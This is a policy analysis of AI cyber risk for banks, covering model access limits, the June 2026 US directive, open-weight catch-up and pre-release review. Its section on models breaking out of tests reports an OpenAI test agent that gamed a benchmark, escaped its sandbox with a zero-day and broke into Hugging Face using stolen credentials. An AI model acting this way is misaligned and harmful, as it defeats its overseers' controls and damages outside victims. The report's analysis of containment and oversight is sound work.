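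A bank can recover its own systems and still be unable to make payments because its cloud provider is down. Buch reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource. Her colleague Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, described banks' reliance on providers as part of a wider problem, Europe's dependence on outsiders for technology and for financial infrastructure such as payment systems.

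The danger to the system can grow even when no single bank is at greater risk. Suppose each of 20 banks runs its own payment software, and each has a 5% chance per year of an attack that stops payments for a day. On average, one bank stops each year, and customers of the other 19 can still pay. Now suppose all 20 buy the software from one supplier, which also has a 5% chance. The average is still one bank stopped for one day each year, but now all 20 stop together about once every 20 years. No bank has a reason to pay much to avoid this, because its own risk is still 5%.

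The supplier has advantages too. It can write one patch and install it for all 20 customers in a night, and it can afford better engineers than a small bank. So pushing banks to use different suppliers would not necessarily make the system safer. Supervisors can ask who depends on whom, test recovery together with the supplier, and require banks to keep a realistic way of switching suppliers. DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to finance, a power Buch pointed to in December.

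Australia's bank regulator adds AI developers to the list of critical suppliers, because a foreign government could cut off a model that a bank relies on to defend itself.

Some of these failures would cross borders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that AI's risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The G7 authorities held a joint cyber exercise for the financial sector in 2026, as they had in earlier years. Such exercises let officials practise decisions that no country can take alone, such as whether to disconnect a large bank from payment systems in several countries, and who tells the public. Britain's new Systemic Resilience Council, which first met on 2 December, brings together regulators and senior people from banks and infrastructure companies to agree on shared domestic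 priorities.

### Have banks become faster?

No public figure shows that banks patch or recover faster than they did in April. The nearest evidence for Europe is the ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the review found weaknesses in cyber security or IT at 92% of them and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. Banks are therefore starting from a weak position, but the review doesn't measure how quickly they patch or recover. The 92% could include both a bank with one out-of-date record and a bank that leaves its public servers unpatched for months.

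The FCA's finding that vulnerabilities are being discovered faster than firms can respond supports the same conclusion. But banks may be improving, since a bank can fix more vulnerabilities than before and still fall behind.

The ECB is best placed to settle the question, since it holds plans from 110 banks and will have their answers to its questionnaire after February. Without naming any bank, it could publish the median number of days between the release of a critical patch and its installation on public servers, along with the figure for the slowest tenth. It could do the same for the time banks need to restore a critical service from clean copies in a test. If it updated both sets of figures every six months, banks could see whether they were slower than their peers, and other supervisors could see whether a letter with one deadline had been enough.

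## Limits on access to the models that find flaws

Even a bank that patches slowly is safer if attackers have to wait for the strongest AI models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early or fuller access to their best cyber models so they could fix flaws before attackers had equal tools. In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to end foreigners' access to two models. The value of these limits depends on how long attackers have to wait and how much defenders repair in the meantime.

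### Who gets access

Anthropic selects which organisations get access through Project Glasswing, which began in April with large technology companies, the bank JPMorgan Chase and others that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Crisanto and colleagues list the payment network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and ENISA among the members.

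On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its filters sent many questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's filters to block even requests that are probably harmless, and that searching for vulnerabilities is one of the blocked tasks. A hospital programmer who asks Fable 5 to check her own code for flaws may therefore get the weaker model's answer.

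Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which began in February, security workers who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they do authorised defensive work. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less often, and doesn't present it as much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

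| Model | Who could use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Fable 5 | Anyone | General work, with many security requests sent to a weaker model |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified security workers | Authorised defensive work, with fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected protectors of critical infrastructure | A wider range of legitimate security tasks |
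| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with the ordinary filters |

A rural water company is unlikely to be on Anthropic's list, and may have nobody who could apply to OpenAI or judge what the model found. Larger organisations can be refused help too. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that when Hugging Face investigated its July break-in, the filters on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic help. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Defenders who expect to need a restricted model in an emergency should get approval beforehand.

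### Eighteen days in June

The US directive reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both new models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some American Glasswing partners kept access to Mythos Preview.

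The government acted because it had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with an imperfect safeguard would stop new releases across the industry.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. All were American, so foreign partners still had no access, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Each of them needed individual approval (The Next Web, 2026).

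The government lifted the control on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Crisanto and colleagues mistakenly date the lifting to 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. To settle the dispute, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which also blocks more harmless requests from programmers writing or debugging code.

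*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that AI companies may need to know their users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check this in June, it could have kept the models running for Americans, though a German bank would still have lost access.

### What foreign banks and governments learned

Politicians in Europe had talked for years about a "kill switch", an American decision to cut off technology their countries rely on. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. According to The Decoder, the European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026)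 treats the episode as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

On 24 June, while the control was still in force, Australia's bank regulator called this risk "sovereign access". Banks already plan for a supplier going bankrupt or being attacked. In this case the supplier was operating normally and wanted to serve its customers, but its government forbade it.

Suppose a bank in Madrid releases a new version of its payment software every two weeks and has Mythos 5 scan each one first. During an 18-day outage, at least one version would be due for release without a scan. The bank could release it unchecked or delay it, along with any security patches it contains. A contract with Anthropic would not prevent this, because a company has to obey its government's orders. Using a second American supplier would only partly reduce the risk, since the US government limited OpenAI's newest models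 in the same month.

The cheapest protection is a downloaded open-weight model that the bank has tested in advance. It will be some months behind the best models, but nobody can withdraw it, and the bank's code never leaves its own computers. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, which is a drawback for European governments. Aspen Digital counts six Chinese models among the best seven in early July, and notes worries about censorship and spying. A bank can reduce the danger by running the model on machines with no outside connection and having people review what it suggests.

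Building a European equivalent would take far longer. On 3 June, nine days before the directive, the Commission proposed laws meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The wider package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but its funding is not settled. European experts disagree about whether to spend heavily on their own models or secure access through contracts and trade policy. June's events are evidence against relying on private contracts, but an agreement between governments could at least require notice before a cut-off.

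### How long a head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On longer attacks in simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025.

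Others get similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, estimated 5.7 months.

AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Mythos 5 with a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in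 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 did not succeed. These numbers are too small to show that Kimi is better, but they support AISI's view that the two are comparable. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused no requests. Neither model could take over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. None of the networks had human defenders.

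Glasswing partners had received Mythos 5 in June, so their head start with it lasted about five months, minus the time they spent locked out. Five months is about as long as one ordinary repair. Makers typically take 96 to 119 days to release a fix and companies another 30 to 60 days to install it, so the whole process takes 126 to 179 days. A defender who finds a flaw too late in the head start can't get it repaired before attackers have an equal model:

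| Head start | Repair takes 126 days | Repair takes 179 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | No flaw fixed in time | No flaw fixed in time |
| 5 months | Flaws found in the first 26 days | No flaw fixed in time |
| 6 months | Flaws found in the first 57 days | Flaws found in the first 4 days |
| 7 months | Flaws found in the first 87 days | Flaws found in the first 34 days |

A browser maker has more time to spare because it can write a fix in weeks and its users' browsers update automatically, while a power company that patches once a year has none. Anyone outside the access programmes benefits from the head start only through the fixes that others produce.

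Attackers may also have a shorter wait than the gap between models suggests. According to Aspen Digital, Niels Provos, the engineer who wrote the old OpenBSD comparison, reproduced some of Mythos's findings with ordinary commercial models. He used a harness, software that gives a model tools and memory and guides it through a long task. If a good harness can make up for several months of model progress, a skilled attacker doesn't need to wait for the next open-weight release.

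On the other hand, each new closed model renews the head start, so defenders who get these models on release always have tools a few months better than the best open-weight ones. Britain's NCSC expects the closed models of December 2026 to have open-weight equals in 2027. This lead is useful to a maker that repairs serious flaws in 30 days, but nearly useless to one that needs six months. Faster repairs therefore make any limit on access more valuable.

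In the post-quantum transition, by contrast, NIST published its standards in 2024, and the last systems have until 2035 to migrate. US agencies had about four months just to write their migration plans, which is as long as the shortest estimate of the entire head start gained by limiting access to AI models. Such limits can't provide the years of notice that the post-quantum approach relied on.

Uren (2026) argued correctly in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could keep the ability to find flaws from attackers for long. But he was premature in claiming, in late June, that open-weight models had caught up with closed ones and that limits on access therefore no longer mattered. GLM-5.2 was then at the level of February's closed models, well short of Mythos, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still five months away.

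### Approval before release

In early May the Trump administration called in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to discuss Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, the administration proposed a compulsory check before release, modelled on FDA drug approval. The much milder executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies show powerful new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

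Ten days later the government used export law to do what the voluntary arrangement could not. Anthropic said afterwards that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June letter had given no details of the security concern, so a developer about to release a model could not have worked out from it what would count as safe enough.

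Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards, much like the scores for software flaws. It would measure how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack this covers, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could learn the method. Governments could use the scale to decide when to act. But the companies drafting it would suffer from a high score, so someone independent should do the scoring.

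Two bills reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, and neither has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow those models or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so if its model could cause catastrophic harm. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent, catastrophic risk. Both bills would give officials explicit power to intervene, whereas in June they had to rely on export law.

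Such powers work on models that run on their developer's computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but Moonshot can't recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded. For that reason, a check before release matters most for open-weight models, but the leading ones come from Chinese companies that don't need American approval. In July the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. A ban would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using them, including Hugging Face in the middle of its investigation, but criminals would have continued to use them.

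Early review of American models can still add to the head start. Simon and colleagues note that under the June order, the government is also meant to use the models to strengthen critical infrastructure before their public release. If defenders had the models for those 30 days, a five-month head start would become six, and in the quicker case the time for finding repairable flaws would grow from 26 days to about 57. If only government testers see the models, the extra month gives defenders no more than what the testers pass on.

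Other governments want to take part in this testing. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called in July for closer international coordination on pre-release tests, and the European Commission plans its own centre for evaluating models in 2027.

### Limits do not repair anything

In the University of Maryland commentary, a former CISA official argues that compulsory vetting is aimed at "the wrong chokepoint". A water company with an unpatched controller is just as vulnerable after the US government approves a model as before. Aspen Digital makes the same criticism of the wider American response, arguing that it put restrictions on models ahead of help for the operators who must defend themselves.

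Glasswing's record shows that delaying access achieves little when repairs are slow. Between late May and early November, maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported open-source flaws a month. At that rate, the roughly 4,500 flaws still open would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more. Another month of restricted access would give maintainers time to fix about 2% of them. If the government paid for enough engineers to fix 1,000 a month, more than a fifth could be fixed in that time.

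So the critics are right about the order of priorities, but restrictions and repairs don't compete for the same resources, because the Commerce Department lawyers who work on restrictions aren't the people who would patch water controllers. The two conflict mainly when a restriction takes a model away from people who are using it for repairs, as the June directive did.

Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, with worked examples and training. Operators need the training because they have to check a model's reports. If a model reports 200 suspected flaws, an operator with no experience of vulnerability research can't tell which ten are dangerous, and may be no safer than before.

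### Models that break out of tests

Limits on access are based on the assumption that the danger comes from whoever is using the model. In the July breach of Hugging Face, the user was OpenAI, the models' own developer. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, the benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agent looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. It used a zero-day to get out of the test environment, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions, and broke in using stolen login details and further flaws.

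The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and took thousands of actions between 9 and 13 July. It reached some internal data and credentials but changed nothing that the public uses. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests, the earliest in April. It had disclosed a fourth by September.

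Crisanto and colleagues stress that the agent had not developed a malicious aim. It pursued a narrow task with tools, time and computing power, and nobody stopped it. They advise banks to judge the risk of the whole system, including what an agent can reach, not just the model. OpenAI proposes combining tests with gradual release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. That is sensible for models in use, but this model escaped before release, so monitoring has to start in the laboratory.

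The official responses so far don't address the problem well. None of the measures in Crisanto and colleagues' survey of financial authorities covers how an AI company must isolate its tests, understandably, since those authorities don't supervise AI companies. The two House bills appeared two days after OpenAI's admission, and a power to order a shutdown helps only after somebody notices that a model is loose. The EU's duty to report exploited flaws may not clearly apply either, because it covers flaws that a "malicious actor" has used, and a company whose test went wrong may not be one.

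Requiring approval before release could increase the risk of a model escaping during testing. Reviewers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so holding more reviews in more places creates more chances for an escape. Governments could require isolation in the reviews they already arrange. The test machines would have no route to the internet, a person with the authority to stop the run would watch it, and the tester would have to warn any outside victim within a day.

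### How far quantum export controls compare

The United States has also restricted exports of quantum computers. Since September 2024, sellers have needed a licence for machines above certain sizes and below certain error rates, and several allies have similar rules. Like the June directive, these rules are meant to delay rivals in gaining a dangerous ability.

A delay helps more in the quantum case. The hospital in the earlier example had five years of messages exposed, but if export controls delayed the quantum computer by two years, only three years of messages would be exposed. Export controls are also easier to enforce on quantum computers, because these are large machines that few companies can build, whereas a model's weights are a file. The two cases are more alike when customers use either technology over the internet, since the provider then has to check who they are.

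The most important difference is that defenders don't need a quantum computer to protect themselves from one. A bank in Madrid can install ML-KEM without one, so the export control on quantum computers barely affects it. The control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, took away a tool that defenders were using to find flaws in their own systems.

In December, limits on AI models reached cryptography too. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some encryption now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Six days later, Anthropic barred all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin links the ban to reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to do less of this work.

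The case for delay is stronger here than with software flaws, because replacing a broken algorithm takes years. But the ban also covers customers who test new algorithms before anyone adopts them. Testing of this kind exposed HAWK's weakness in time. Anthropic could give NIST's outside reviewers access after an identity check, as OpenAI does for security workers.
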